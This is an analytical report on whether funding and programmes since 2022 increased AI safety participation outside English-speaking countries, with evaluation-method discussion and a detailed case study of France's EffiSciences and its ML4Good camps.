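# AI safety field-building outside English-speaking countries since 2022: did funding and programmes raise participation?

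## The shortage of AI safety researchers outside English-speaking countries, and four explanations of it

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Technical researchers study how models arrive at their answers, test whether they can do dangerous things, or look for training methods that make them behave as their developers intend (the problem of "alignment"). Policy work includes drafting rules for AI companies and advising governments. Most people in both kinds of work live in the United States or Britain. Since 2022, organisers in continental Europe, India, Latin America and East Asia have started groups, courses and fellowships, some of them with philanthropic money. Bringing people into a research field in this way is called field-building. We can now ask whether people in those places took part once local programmes existed.

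Newcomers usually enter the field in steps. They learn the basic arguments in a course, often online. They may then attend a bootcamp (a short, intensive training programme), followed by a research fellowship under a mentor, and some then get jobs. *On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety* adds informal steps: going to events, meeting people, volunteering on projects and producing visible work, until an employer or funder can assess the candidate.

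MATS, a leading fellowship, began as a part-time project of Stanford students. For autumn 2026 it offered ten weeks of mentorship from researchers at companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Fellows would also receive $5,000 a month for living expenses, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. The programme is hard to get into, and in one round, around 2024, it accepted about 7% of applicants.

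### How many people work on AI safety

The number of people working full time on the risks of advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The recent figure rests on two counts by one analyst, who found about 400 full-time equivalents (FTE, the working time of one full-time person) in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Technical work accounted for 300 of the first total and 600 of the second. *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?*, published in January 2023, separately estimated 400, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000.

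These numbers are rough, and the method behind them could miss researchers outside English-speaking countries. The analyst listed organisations and estimated how many people at each worked on safety, using staff pages, LinkedIn and, in 2022, questions to employees. In 2025 the analyst found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then checked their websites. About 80 of the technical researchers counted in 2022 belonged to no listed organisation, and the analyst found them among people who posted on the Alignment Forum, an English-language discussion site. A researcher in Osaka or São Paulo who published only in Japanese or Portuguese had little chance of being counted.

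The 2022 list omits Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation founded in 2020 that appears in the 2025 list with eight people. Readers of the 2025 list complained that it still left out dozens of organisations, and one, an academic, suggested looking first at Chinese research institutes. The same reader pointed out that the lists count people who work at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. They leave out university researchers who work on the same problems under another label, though counts of published papers include some of these researchers.

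Both lists also omit volunteers almost entirely. Neither has an entry from India, Latin America or Japan, though the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit, had about 100 active members in its online workspace by June 2024, as its chair Takahashi reported in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (2024). Those members' contribution is more than zero but less than 100 FTE.

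Other errors inflate the counts. The 2025 list gives 25 FTE to a Cambridge research centre where one staff member guessed that perhaps a quarter of the work concerned the most advanced AI. It gives 50 to the European AI Office, a regulator in Brussels, making it the largest entry outside the English-speaking countries and a tenth of the non-technical total. The 2022 count covered only work to reduce existential risk, meaning human extinction or something about as bad and as permanent. The 2025 list included a broader set of policy bodies, several of which had existed for years, so some of the growth from 400 to 1,100 comes from broader criteria.

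Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 count for 2026, and 80,000 Hours still relied on it that spring. Its other guides give different numbers because they count different groups. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives a figure of about 1,000 people working on alignment and control, while *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from February 2026, gives a figure of a few thousand working on the most important challenges from AI.

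Two other figures suggest that the 2025 head-count of 1,100 is now much too low. Field-building organisations expected to train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026. BlueDot Impact, which has run introductory courses since 2021, has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours says that nearly 1,000 of them work full-time in AI safety. If that figure and the head-count were both right and used the same definition, almost the entire field would have taken one provider's courses, so the head-count probably left out many jobs held by BlueDot's alumni.

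### What existed abroad at the start of 2022

Even with a generous allowance for missed groups, there were few AI safety researchers outside English-speaking countries. Among the 21 named technical organisations in the 2022 count, the largest in continental Europe was GoodAI in Prague, with about ten people; a research group in the same city had two. In France, the non-profit EffiSciences was founded only in January 2022. By mid-2023 it had about 20 volunteers and four employees, who split their time between AI, biological risks and climate change, according to Dana, Ségerie and Berthet's *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit*.

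Japan held its first conference on alignment in 2023. The organisers, the London company Conjecture and the Tokyo company Araya, wrote in their *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* that AI safety was discussed there but that alignment ideas "have received very little attention". The first introductory alignment course in Japanese followed in July 2024. That summer, Takahashi still saw only "a minor presence of Japanese researchers" in the field.

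Work on catastrophic risks from future AI systems was scarce in Japan, but other dangers of AI did receive attention. Academics there had organised discussions of AI and society since 2015, and a ministry drafted guidelines for AI research in 2017. These efforts focused on bias, privacy, copyright and other present harms, so a count using a broader definition of safety would have been higher.

China had a similar gap. Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues wrote a survey of approaches to alignment that drew on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and other Western works. According to an answer to the forum question *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, their article acknowledged how little attention people in China gave to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The ideas had evidently reached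 senior Chinese researchers, but a field had not yet formed around them.

### Four explanations

Why so few people? The answers on offer fall under four headings: supply, culture, language and networks.

The supply-side explanation is that able and interested people live everywhere, but few take part because the places, pay, mentors or jobs are missing where they live. The organisers of the LATAM Research Fellowship stated this view in their 2024 proposal for a 12-week programme to connect Latin American students and professionals with experienced researchers. They hypothesised that the region had significant untapped talent without the usual points of access, because most opportunities and resources were in the Global North. They planned to admit only Latin Americans and to look beyond traditional credentials. For a first round, they wanted five mentors in governance and two in alignment,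 each to give a team an hour a week.

That proposal was a request for mentors, not for a building or a large budget. "Supply" covers at least four things, and a programme can provide one without the others.

- Places are seats on a course, bootcamp or fellowship that a person can actually take up. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* picks out a group of applicants who fail because of visas, location, timing or money, whatever their talent.
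- Organisers' pay decides whether somebody can run a local group as a job. Volunteers can start one. Keeping it going through exams, a move or a new employer is harder.
- Mentors are scarce everywhere, including in Berkeley and London. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so money alone cannot quickly produce more of them.
- Jobs are the paid posts at the end of the route. Some policy posts require residence in Washington or Brussels, or a particular citizenship, which a fellowship in Bogotá or Bangalore cannot supply.

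A bootcamp lasts a week or two and may leave its graduates with nobody to supervise their next project. Paying an organiser may produce a reading group in a city with no relevant employers. In either case, people would turn up but few would stay in the field. That outcome is compatible with the supply-side view, but not with the hope that any one grant will be enough.

The cultural explanation holds that money would not help much, because local values, beliefs or academic norms make the subject unattractive. People have argued this most explicitly about Japan. In May 2022, the blog post *Who's losing sleep at the prospect of AIs going rogue?* answered, "As far as I can tell, not the Japanese." It cited the long Japanese interest in humanlike robots and Frederik Schodt's account of Shinto ceremonies in the early days of industrial robotics. In *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, the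 conference organisers suggested that Japan seems more optimistic about technology than the West, and that underlying assumptions with Buddhist and Shinto roots lead people to conclude that a superintelligence would be conscious and "aligned by default". People who believe this would see no alignment problem to work on, even if they were offered a good stipend.

A founding member of AI Safety Tokyo, a lawyer with twelve years in the city, responded to the forum question *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan?* and guessed that abstract arguments for AI safety would never gain a foothold in the country. Typical arguments go from general premises to a small chance of one very specific disaster, and then to a demand for urgent action. The lawyer thought Japanese audiences respond better to a case built from context, such as a high chance of social disruption that calls for gathering information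 now. Much of the early AI safety community came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some European organisers of effective altruism groups had a similar impression of France, Italy and Spain, where they found audiences quick to distrust anything that sounded utilitarian.

This evidence is mostly impressions, and people can interpret the same culture either way. *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* describes a country that values safety and caution, where the obstacle is the lack of a clear route to funding. The conference organisers themselves had found Japanese researchers receptive on earlier trips, and they had to turn people away from the event for lack of room. Still, the cultural view has support within Japan. A Japanese participant in the *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan?* discussion wrote that many people there, from an animist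 and polytheist background, ask how AGI and humanity can flourish together. Three people at ALIGN have proposed a research field on that question. Here culture seems to have affected what people wanted to study more than whether they wanted to study AI safety at all, which is a weaker claim than that the Japanese are indifferent to it.

Another explanation is that the texts, courses and discussions are in English, which keeps out people who read it slowly or speak it badly. *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?* makes this argument about China. Its author knew of no Mandarin equivalent of the main introductory course and believed that most alignment projects were aimed at English speakers, but admitted to having spent very little time looking. For Latin America, *How do language barriers in EA conferences hinder global…* complains that effective altruism conferences and AI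 safety workshops run mainly in English, without routine interpretation.

Machine translation now solves much of the reading problem, so the language explanation should be weaker today than it was in 2022. *Why haven't we auto-translated all AI alignment content?* calls the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro a pretty good translator and the cost very low. Translation software is less helpful in conversation. The Japanese participant quoted above apologised for a late reply, which had gone through translation software first. That works on a forum, but less well in an interview or over dinner at a conference.

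The network explanation is that entry into the field depends on personal contacts in a few cities abroad. Employers and funders cannot easily judge a stranger with an unfamiliar degree, so they rely on people they know who have met the candidate at an office in Berkeley or an event in London. *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination* observes that much of the discussion of AI risk takes place at effective altruism groups and conferences. Using this existing infrastructure let the field grow fast, but nobody can advertise those conferences to outsiders as AI safety events, so a machine-learning student in Milan or Warsaw may never hear of the one where they could meet useful contacts. If this explanation is right, even an online course in fluent Italian would teach the student in Milan the subject without providing the contacts needed to enter the field.

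All four explanations can be partly true, and they overlap. A mentor is both a kind of supply and a contact. A course in Portuguese removes a language barrier and also creates new places. *On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety* argues that someone in mid-career may face tight money, mismatched credentials, weak networks, unfamiliar norms and the work of translation all at once. Removing just one real obstacle may then have no visible effect.

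### Which countries count as Anglophone

"Anglophone" here means the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. All other countries count as non-Anglophone, including India and Singapore, though those two fit the category badly. Their universities teach largely in English, so a student at a good one can read the standard texts and sit an interview without much trouble. But they share other obstacles with the rest of the group. Both are far from Berkeley and London, and an Indian applicant to a fellowship there needs a visa. Counting them as Anglophone would hide those obstacles. The drawback of this grouping is that a rise in Indian participation provides little evidence about countries where students would have to learn the subject in a second language.

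## What would distinguish the explanations

Suppose a funder opens a fellowship in a city that has never had one, with twenty places, a stipend and teaching in English. The four explanations make different predictions about who will apply, finish, later publish research and get a paid post in the field. An explanation can correctly predict who applies but not who gets a paid post.

| Explanation | Applying | Finishing | Publishing | Holding a paid post |
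|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Many local applicants per place, in later rounds too | Most finish | Rises if mentoring continues | Rises where there are jobs that graduates can take |
| Culture | Few local applicants, even with a stipend | Most of the few finish | Little, or on locally favoured topics | Few graduates look for one |
| Language | Mostly fluent English speakers, and many more after translation | Weaker English speakers drop out | More in the local language than in English | Local posts more than foreign ones |
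| Networks | Mostly people who already know someone in the field | Most finish | Rises with well-connected mentors | Few, unless somebody introduces graduates to employers |

The supply and culture explanations differ most in what they predict about people's first step into the field. If a shortage of places was the obstacle, local people should apply as soon as places open and keep applying in the second and third rounds, after the first enthusiasts have taken part. If local values make the subject unattractive, a stipend will draw only a few people, many of them foreigners or people who studied abroad.

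The move from training into a job is harder to explain, because a shortage of jobs and a shortage of contacts would both leave trained people without work in the field. Graduates who are free to move abroad could help distinguish these explanations. If contacts are the problem, these graduates should start getting offers once someone introduces them to employers in London. If the problem is a lack of jobs at home, introductions will help only those who leave.

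A programme may get few applicants because, for cultural reasons, few local students are interested in AI safety, or because the organisers advertised on an English-language forum that few of them read. The organisers could check this cheaply by sending a translated advertisement through a university's computer science department. If applications then jump, culture was not the main obstacle.

Programmes rarely change one thing at a time. For example, the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026. Its announcement, the University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025), offered flights from anywhere in the world, accommodation, $3,000 a month and mentors from Google DeepMind, Oxford and MIT. If the fellows do well, we still won't know which of these they had lacked.

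### Why a full programme proves little

Participation rises almost by definition after a programme opens, because nobody can fill a place before it exists. If a twenty-place bootcamp fills up, local bootcamp attendance rises from zero to twenty, and only unfilled places could have counted against the claim that participation rose.

A programme would probably fill its places even where almost nobody cares about AI safety. Suppose that in a city of five million people, one in 100,000 would like to spend ten days studying the subject. That makes fifty people for twenty places, so the organisers would have to turn most of them away even if everyone else in the city were hostile to the subject.

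Three other signs are more informative, though each has its own problems: how many local people apply for each place, what happens outside the programme, and where participants work afterwards.

Applications per place need a benchmark, because AI safety programmes in the main hubs turn people away too. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the fellowship, which works mainly from Berkeley and London, received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers, or roughly 18 applicants per place. Many of those who missed out were probably good enough. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the applicants in that round said they had applied before. Mentors put 15.2% of these returning applicants on their ranked lists, against 6.2% of first-timers. Some of the difference may come from familiarity with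 the form, but mentors later wanted at least some people whom MATS had once rejected.

Programme places are scarce everywhere, so a supply-side explanation can account for the gap between countries only if places are scarcer in Warsaw or São Paulo than in London, relative to the number of able and interested people. A waiting list in São Paulo is weak evidence for this if the waiting list in London is just as long. The São Paulo list is better evidence against the cultural explanation, provided that the people on it are local.

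Cape Town shows how misleading acceptance rates can be as a measure of how short a programme is of places. AI Safety South Africa, a local non-profit, ran the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship there, on subjects such as how AI systems behave when they interact. Manifund's *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a crowdfunding appeal, reported more than 1,000 applicants when the organisers had money for six fellows, at about $20,500 each. They eventually took ten. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* gives the acceptance rate as about 1 in 100. By that measure, the shortage of places in Cape Town is more than five times as severe as at MATS.

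The ten fellows, though, came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, so at most three were South African. The organisers wanted an international pool, and one of their stated aims was to offer an option to researchers who face visa restrictions elsewhere. The 1,000 applications are therefore evidence that many people around the world want a funded fellowship with famous mentors, but very weak evidence of demand in South Africa. Two introductory courses that AI Safety South Africa hosted earlier, each with more than 100 participants, are probably better evidence of local demand.

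Some programmes ask for regional applicants, which makes their numbers easier to interpret. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps in several parts of the world, tells applicants in its *Autumn '26 Re-application* to choose the camp in their own region, partly to reduce travel and partly to build regional communities. Applicants to a weekend event in one city, such as the Bogotá site of a June 2026 hackathon, should be even more local, since few people would travel far for a weekend.

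Activity outside the programme isn't limited by the number of places on it, so it can rise or stay flat whatever the organisers do. It includes unfunded reading groups, student theses on alignment, and papers by researchers who never attended. If a funded bootcamp runs for three years and no such activity appears in the city, the supply-side explanation looks less plausible. This activity is hard to find, though, because the people involved may work in other languages or under other labels, which is also why head-counts of the field miss them.

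Careers take longer to observe, and organisers can count researchers by country of origin or by country of residence. If an Indian graduate of a fellowship in Bangalore takes a job in London, the number of Indian researchers in the field rises, but the number of people working on AI safety in India does not. Both counts are valid, but judging whether India has become a place where people do this work requires the count by residence.

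### Other reasons participation might have risen

We would like to have a natural experiment, a change that reached some places but not others and that the researcher did not arrange. If a funder had chosen cities at random in 2022 and paid for a programme in each, later differences between those cities and the rest would be fairly good evidence of the funding's effect. No funder did this, and programmes mostly start where volunteers are already active, because someone has to write the application and find a venue.

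Cape Town again fits the pattern, because AI Safety South Africa had already run its two courses and received $117,000 in general support from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) before the fellowship opened. If Cape Town has more AI safety researchers than Nairobi in 2028, the fellowship may have produced them, or the people who brought it to Cape Town might have done so without it. Funders have good reasons to back groups with a track record, but each time they do, the comparison between funded and unfunded cities becomes less useful.

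Timing is also a problem, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, around the time the first new programmes abroad were starting, and interest in AI rose everywhere. In Ipsos' *Gen AI goes mainstream*, 52% of people across the countries surveyed were nervous about products and services that use AI, 13 percentage points more than in December 2021. *Timeline of AI safety* lists later events such as an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and new government safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Any of these could have led a student in Lyon or Buenos Aires to look for a course.

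It is less clear how much of this general interest turned into interest in AI safety. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?*, written a few months after the release, estimated that worldwide searches about AI had roughly tripled in under a year. Searches about AI alignment had roughly quadrupled in two years, from a very low level, but the author could not tell from the graph whether ChatGPT had affected them.

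MATS's own figures give a rough baseline for judging growth in applications to a new programme. Its completed applications rose from 1,184 in the sixth cohort to 2,210 in the tenth, with 878, 1,454 and 1,296 in the cohorts between. If applications to a bootcamp in Warsaw doubled over the same period, they would have grown about as fast as those to an established fellowship in Berkeley, so the doubling would not show that Poland was catching up.

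Participants may also be unrepresentative of the country. An English-language group in Tokyo can be full of foreign engineers, and a bootcamp in Mexico City can fill with students home from American universities. These people have already overcome the language barrier, and many have contacts abroad. Their attendance shows that they had lacked places, but it is poor evidence about students who have studied only in Japanese or Spanish. To learn about those students, organisers need to record where participants went to school and what language they work in.

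Finally, a programme graduate who gets a job may displace another candidate. If a London organisation hires a graduate of a French bootcamp for a post that an equally good British candidate would have taken, the field is no larger. Displacement matters more for junior research posts, for which the fellowships train many candidates, than for senior posts, which employers struggle to fill. It matters less to the question of who takes part, because hiring the French graduate still makes the field slightly less Anglophone.

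### Comparing a country with itself and with a neighbour

Economists use a standard method called difference-in-differences to account for worldwide shocks such as the release of ChatGPT. They measure the change over time in a place that got the programme, then subtract the change over the same period in a similar place that did not. This removes the effect of anything that affected both places equally.

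In the most famous case, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992. Card and Krueger compared the change in fast-food employment there between February and November of that year with the change in neighbouring Pennsylvania. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025), a paper on modelling people's life histories, recounts the study and explains that Pennsylvania's change stands in for what would have happened in New Jersey without the increase. Economists call this the counterfactual.

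Here is the same method applied to AI safety, with invented numbers. One country gets a bootcamp in 2023 and its neighbour does not.

| Invented example | People active in 2022 | People active in 2025 | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with a bootcamp | 20 | 50 | 30 | 2.5 times |
| Country without one | 5 | 15 | 10 | 3 times |

A simple before-and-after comparison would count all 30 newcomers as the bootcamp's effect. The neighbour gained 10 without a bootcamp, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 30 minus 10, or 20 extra people.

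That answer depends on the parallel trends assumption, which here means that the first country would also have gained 10 people without the bootcamp. But the neighbour's gain of 10 was also a tripling. If the first country had tripled too, it would have reached 60 without any bootcamp, and its actual figure of 50 would mean that the bootcamp had reduced participation by 10 people. The estimated effect is therefore plus 20 if the comparison uses absolute growth and minus 10 if it uses proportional growth. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) notes that trends which are parallel on one scale are usually not parallel on another, so in most applications the estimate changes with the scale.

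Whether to compare growth in percentages or in numbers of people depends on how people enter AI safety. If newcomers mostly hear about the subject from friends who already work on it, a group of 20 should recruit more people than a group of 5, and percentages are the better guide. If they mostly come because of something in the news, the size of the existing group matters less. Two countries with similar numbers of students should then gain similar numbers of people, and counts are the better guide. Nobody knows how many people come by each route, and with groups this small, the choice of measure could easily change whether funding and programmes appear to have raised participation.

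Researchers usually check whether participation in the two places followed parallel trends before the change. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) warns that this check cannot settle the matter, because trends can be parallel beforehand and then diverge for some other reason. The check is even weaker here because most of the countries in question had almost nobody working on AI safety in 2020 and 2021. Their trends would look parallel even if one country already had a dozen motivated volunteers about to start a group.

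The subtraction removes ChatGPT's effect only if that effect was equally strong in both countries. In the Ipsos survey, people in English-speaking countries were the most nervous about AI, from 62% in Ireland to 69% in Australia, so France is easier to compare with Spain than with Britain. Even between France and Spain, the country with more volunteers in late 2022 was better placed to turn a surge in public interest into members.

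### What the programmes have measured so far

Comparing accepted and rejected applicants avoids some of the problems of comparing countries. A programme that rejects most of its applicants could find out what they did afterwards. In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's talent programmes to see which had done so. The specialist used AI to find and extract published results, then checked every figure against the live web page.

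None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison group, such as rejected applicants, matched outsiders or people chosen at random. Two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their claims. One gave a full cost per outcome, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. BlueDot Impact, for instance, advertised that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", without defining such a role or giving the number of graduates behind the percentage. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking participants. EffiSciences in France has also estimated its own effect.

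Most of the audited programmes are in English-speaking countries. MATS works from Berkeley and London, BlueDot Impact is in London (*Who we are*), ERA and MARS are in Cambridge, and the Horizon Fellowship trains people for policy work in Washington. Talos, which prepares people for policy careers in Brussels, is the clearest exception. AI Safety Camp and Apart Research recruit internationally and do much of their work online. None of the audited programmes is specific to India, Latin America or East Asia. The audit therefore shows that even the best-funded part of the field has published little evidence of its effects, but not whether smaller programmes elsewhere do better. ML4Good was not among the 17, but the audit prompted it to publish an impact assessment with a survey response rate and a full cost per outcome. The assessment had no comparison group either, but ML4Good said it would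 aim for one with its next cohort.

People who join AI safety programmes were often heading for the field anyway. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but it accepts only about one applicant in 18, and some of those people would have found such jobs without it. In one survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. An auditor suspected that these people would probably have got into alignment research by another route. However, most alumni did not say they would have come unpaid, which is some support for the view that money matters.

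The auditor proposed comparing applicants just above the admission line with those just below it, a method known as regression discontinuity. Selectors cannot rank people precisely, so the last person admitted and the first person rejected should be about equally able. If the admitted group is much more likely to be working full-time on AI safety eighteen months later, the programme probably made the difference. Programmes already hold the scores and could find most of the outcomes on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. They would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use the data this way.

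Most cohorts are too small to give a clear answer alone, so several programmes would have to pool their data. Some rejected applicants join another fellowship or, like a quarter of the MATS pool, apply again, which makes the accepted and rejected groups more alike than they should be. MATS also has no single cutoff. In 2026, software scored the applicants to its largest track, about 600 went forward, and individual mentors then ranked those who had applied to them.

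Someone at ML4Good raised a more basic objection, arguing that a camp of 15 exists mostly for its best three participants. A comparison of applicants at the margin of acceptance would never include them. When another commenter raised a similar worry, the auditor answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right. A funder can use the method to decide whether to pay for five more places, but not whether to close the programme.

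Ryan Kidd of MATS defended the fellowship on other grounds, writing that its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that not every placement has to be one that would never have happened otherwise. Kidd cited an earlier survey, the *MATS alumni impact analysis*, in which 78% of respondents thought that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Kidd also disclosed that Coefficient Giving had carried out detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. The audit's count of zero therefore covers only what programmes have published, and funders may know more.

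Other commentators proposed admitting some applicants by lottery. Kidd objected that unpaid mentors choose their own fellows and that, with advanced AI perhaps a few years away, a weaker cohort could be a setback. That is a fair objection to a lottery, but it doesn't apply to the auditor's proposal, which uses decisions the mentors have already made. The survey is a poor substitute because "possibly" can mean a wide range of likelihoods and alumni cannot know what they would have done. MATS itself describes alumni's answers to a similar survey in 2025 as "not a controlled estimate".

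Bringing people into the field sooner also matters less to the question of whether participation rose in a particular country, because the effect is temporary. If a fellowship in São Paulo brings people in six months early, the number of Brazilian researchers rises for a while and then returns to where it would have been.

The comparison of near misses could test the supply-side explanation if programmes in different countries ran it. An applicant who narrowly misses a place in London can apply to several other fellowships nearby, while one who narrowly misses a place on the only fellowship in Bogotá has fewer options. If a shortage of places is holding people back, the gap in later outcomes between admitted and rejected applicants should be wider in Bogotá. If rejected applicants do as well as admitted ones in both cities, either something other than a shortage of places is holding people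 back or there is no barrier.

The nearest thing to such a study is a difference-in-differences survey of EAGxAustralia 2023, an effective altruism conference in Melbourne, published by Fodor and Tidmarsh in 2024. They questioned attendees before the conference and again six months later, and put the same questions to people with some involvement in the movement who did not attend. The survey used 20 numerical measures, including events attended, friends in the movement, and how recently respondents had applied for a grant or a job.

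Only donations changed significantly more in one group than in the other, which the paper attributes to a badly worded question. The question covered the past six months, so people who give once a year, at the end of the Australian tax year in June, appeared to have stopped giving. Neither group changed much on anything else.

The study can't rule out that conferences have an effect. Only 78 people completed both surveys, after about 42% had dropped out. A researcher who commented on the study calculated that a sample of this size had a 22.8% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 on the survey's scales, and that a reliable test would need about 200 people in each group. The groups also differed from the start, with attendees averaging 12.9 friends in the movement and non-attendees 4.9, probably because more of the attendees were students. The survey also took place in an English-speaking country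 and measured involvement in effective altruism rather than careers in AI safety.

The evaluation cost roughly 10,000 Australian dollars, about a third of the cost of funding one fellow in Cape Town. For a larger conference, Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested taking about sixty borderline applicants, admitting half at random, and paying all of them to answer a survey six months later. A twenty-place bootcamp is too small to do this in one round, but a network that runs the same bootcamp in several countries could gather enough applicants over a year or two.

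## France: EffiSciences and the French Center for AI Safety

The organisers of EffiSciences, a French non-profit founded in January 2022, have documented their work in unusual detail. In June 2023 they published results for its AI safety unit, including the projects that failed. Several of them founded the French Center for AI Safety (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, or CeSIA) in 2024.

| Date | Activity | Money |
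|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | EffiSciences begins | No known grant |
| By late July 2022 | | FTX Future Fund recommends $135,000 |
| Before November 2022 | First ML4Good camp | |
| October 2022 | Hackathon with about 150 students | |
| November 2022 | Four study groups start | FTX collapses |
| January 2023 | | Open Philanthropy gives $9,600 |
| By June 2023 | Second camp and three accredited courses | |
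| During 2023 | | Open Philanthropy gives $205,000 |
| July and August 2023 | Camp for international applicants | |
| Spring 2024 | CeSIA begins | CeSIA raises a first $150,000 |

### Whether the activity came before the money

The volunteers started before any of these grants. The FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, was created in February 2022, a month after EffiSciences. The group probably already had some connection to funders, because Florent Berthet, who became its executive director, had earlier co-founded and run EA France, the national effective altruism organisation.

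Open Philanthropy's first grant to EffiSciences, which it described as a university student group, was $9,600. By then EffiSciences had run a camp and a large hackathon, a short event at which teams compete on a technical problem. The later Open Philanthropy grant of $205,000 also covered biological risks and climate change, so the AI unit may have received only part of it.

The volunteers did have some funding. The first two camps and two hackathons cost roughly €44,000, several times the first Open Philanthropy grant. The most likely source of the rest is the $135,000 FTX grant, but it is unclear how much of it reached EffiSciences. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and some researchers never received money that the fund had promised them, according to a Reuters report carried by ABI (2023), the American Bankruptcy Institute.

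So the volunteers were involved before there was funding, and the expensive programmes probably followed it. The supply-side explanation predicts roughly this order, but, as in Cape Town, the funders picked a group that was already active.

Most members of the study groups that began in November 2022 had already attended a camp, so the first camp took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. ChatGPT therefore cannot explain the initial interest, but it may have contributed to interest during 2023.

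### Results of the first year

The group's most successful programme was ML4Good, a ten-day camp in a rented country house with two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees. EffiSciences based it on a three-week course from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in Berkeley. For the first several days, trainees spend about seven hours a day programming. They learn PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, and build a transformer (the design behind today's language models) from scratch. They cover the arguments about AI risk in the evenings and spend the last days on reading and small projects. *ML for Good*, an early EffiSciences call for applicants, offered free places and help with travel. It asked for strong motivation, a little coding experience and at least a year of higher education that included mathematics.

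The group also taught the Turing Seminar, a for-credit course at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris and at ENS Paris-Saclay, whose MVA master's degree trains many of France's best AI researchers. The seminar's ten two-hour sessions start with what current AI can do, move to how it might cause serious harm, and end with interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

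Dana and colleagues reported the following results.

| Activity | Times run | People reached | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good camps | 2 | 36 | 16 became highly involved |
| Turing Seminar | 3 | 40 | 5 wanted further training, 2 planned to teach the course |
| One-day version of the seminar | 3 | 45 | No figure |
| EffiSciences' own hackathons | 2 | 150 | 3 became highly involved |
| Apart Research hackathons, hosted in France | 4 | No figure | 3 prizes, no finished publication |
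| Talks | Several | 250 | About 10 stayed in contact |
| Study groups | 4 | 20 | Remote groups soon stopped meeting |

The organisers reported reaching 700 students in total and counted 43 people as highly engaged. They defined "highly engaged" broadly, including people with policy jobs or research internships as well as people who were teaching themselves, writing blog posts or helping to run a course. The camps and EffiSciences' own hackathons account for 19 of the 43. Some of the others were the founders and volunteers of the AI unit itself, whom the organisers counted as a separate group.

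To compare its programmes, the group estimated how many "counterfactual full-time equivalents" (FTE) each produced. The organisers estimated how much time each programme's recruits would spend on AI safety in the coming months, and counted only the part they thought was due to EffiSciences. For example, a student who gives half of each week to AI safety after a camp, but would have given a tenth of it anyway, adds 0.4 FTE. By this method the two camps produced 7.4 FTE, or 3.7 each. The 43 highly engaged people together came to 23 FTE, about half a working week per person.

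The 7.4 FTE estimate depends on the organisers' guesses about what each person would otherwise have done. They were evaluating their own programmes without a comparison group while raising money. I trust the count of 16 "highly involved" camp graduates more, although that label was also the organisers' own.

The 23 FTE would equal nearly 6% of the 400 FTE counted worldwide for 2022, but the French figure includes students who were still learning the subject.

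### What a camp cost per recruit

The camps cost about €900 per participant, or €32,400 for 36 participants. For 7.4 additional full-time people, that is roughly €4,400 each.

That would be very cheap. The €900 probably covers the house and the food but not the work of preparing and teaching the camp, some of which volunteers did. If each camp took four months of work, paid at €4,000 a month, the total for two camps would rise to €64,400, or about €8,700 per FTE. If the true effect was also half of what the organisers claimed, the cost per FTE would double to about €17,400, close to what the Cape Town organisers needed for a single fellow.

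Even the higher estimate covers only "the coming months", so a student who returns to ordinary machine learning after half a year counts the same as one who stays in AI safety for a decade. It also excludes the stipends, supervision and computing that a camp graduate needs to become a researcher.

The cost per person who became highly involved is a cruder measure, but it doesn't depend on guesses about FTE. It was about €2,000 for the camps and about €4,000 for EffiSciences' own hackathons, which cost about €12,000 and led to three people becoming highly involved. The organisers thought they had spent too much time and money on the hackathons. Some of the camps' advantage must come from selection, because a student willing to give up ten days is already keener than most people who attend a hackathon.

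### Keen students, few internships

Talks reached more people than any other activity but engaged hardly any of them. Dana and colleagues concluded that students need one-to-one contact before they get involved, though talks did help the group become known at universities.

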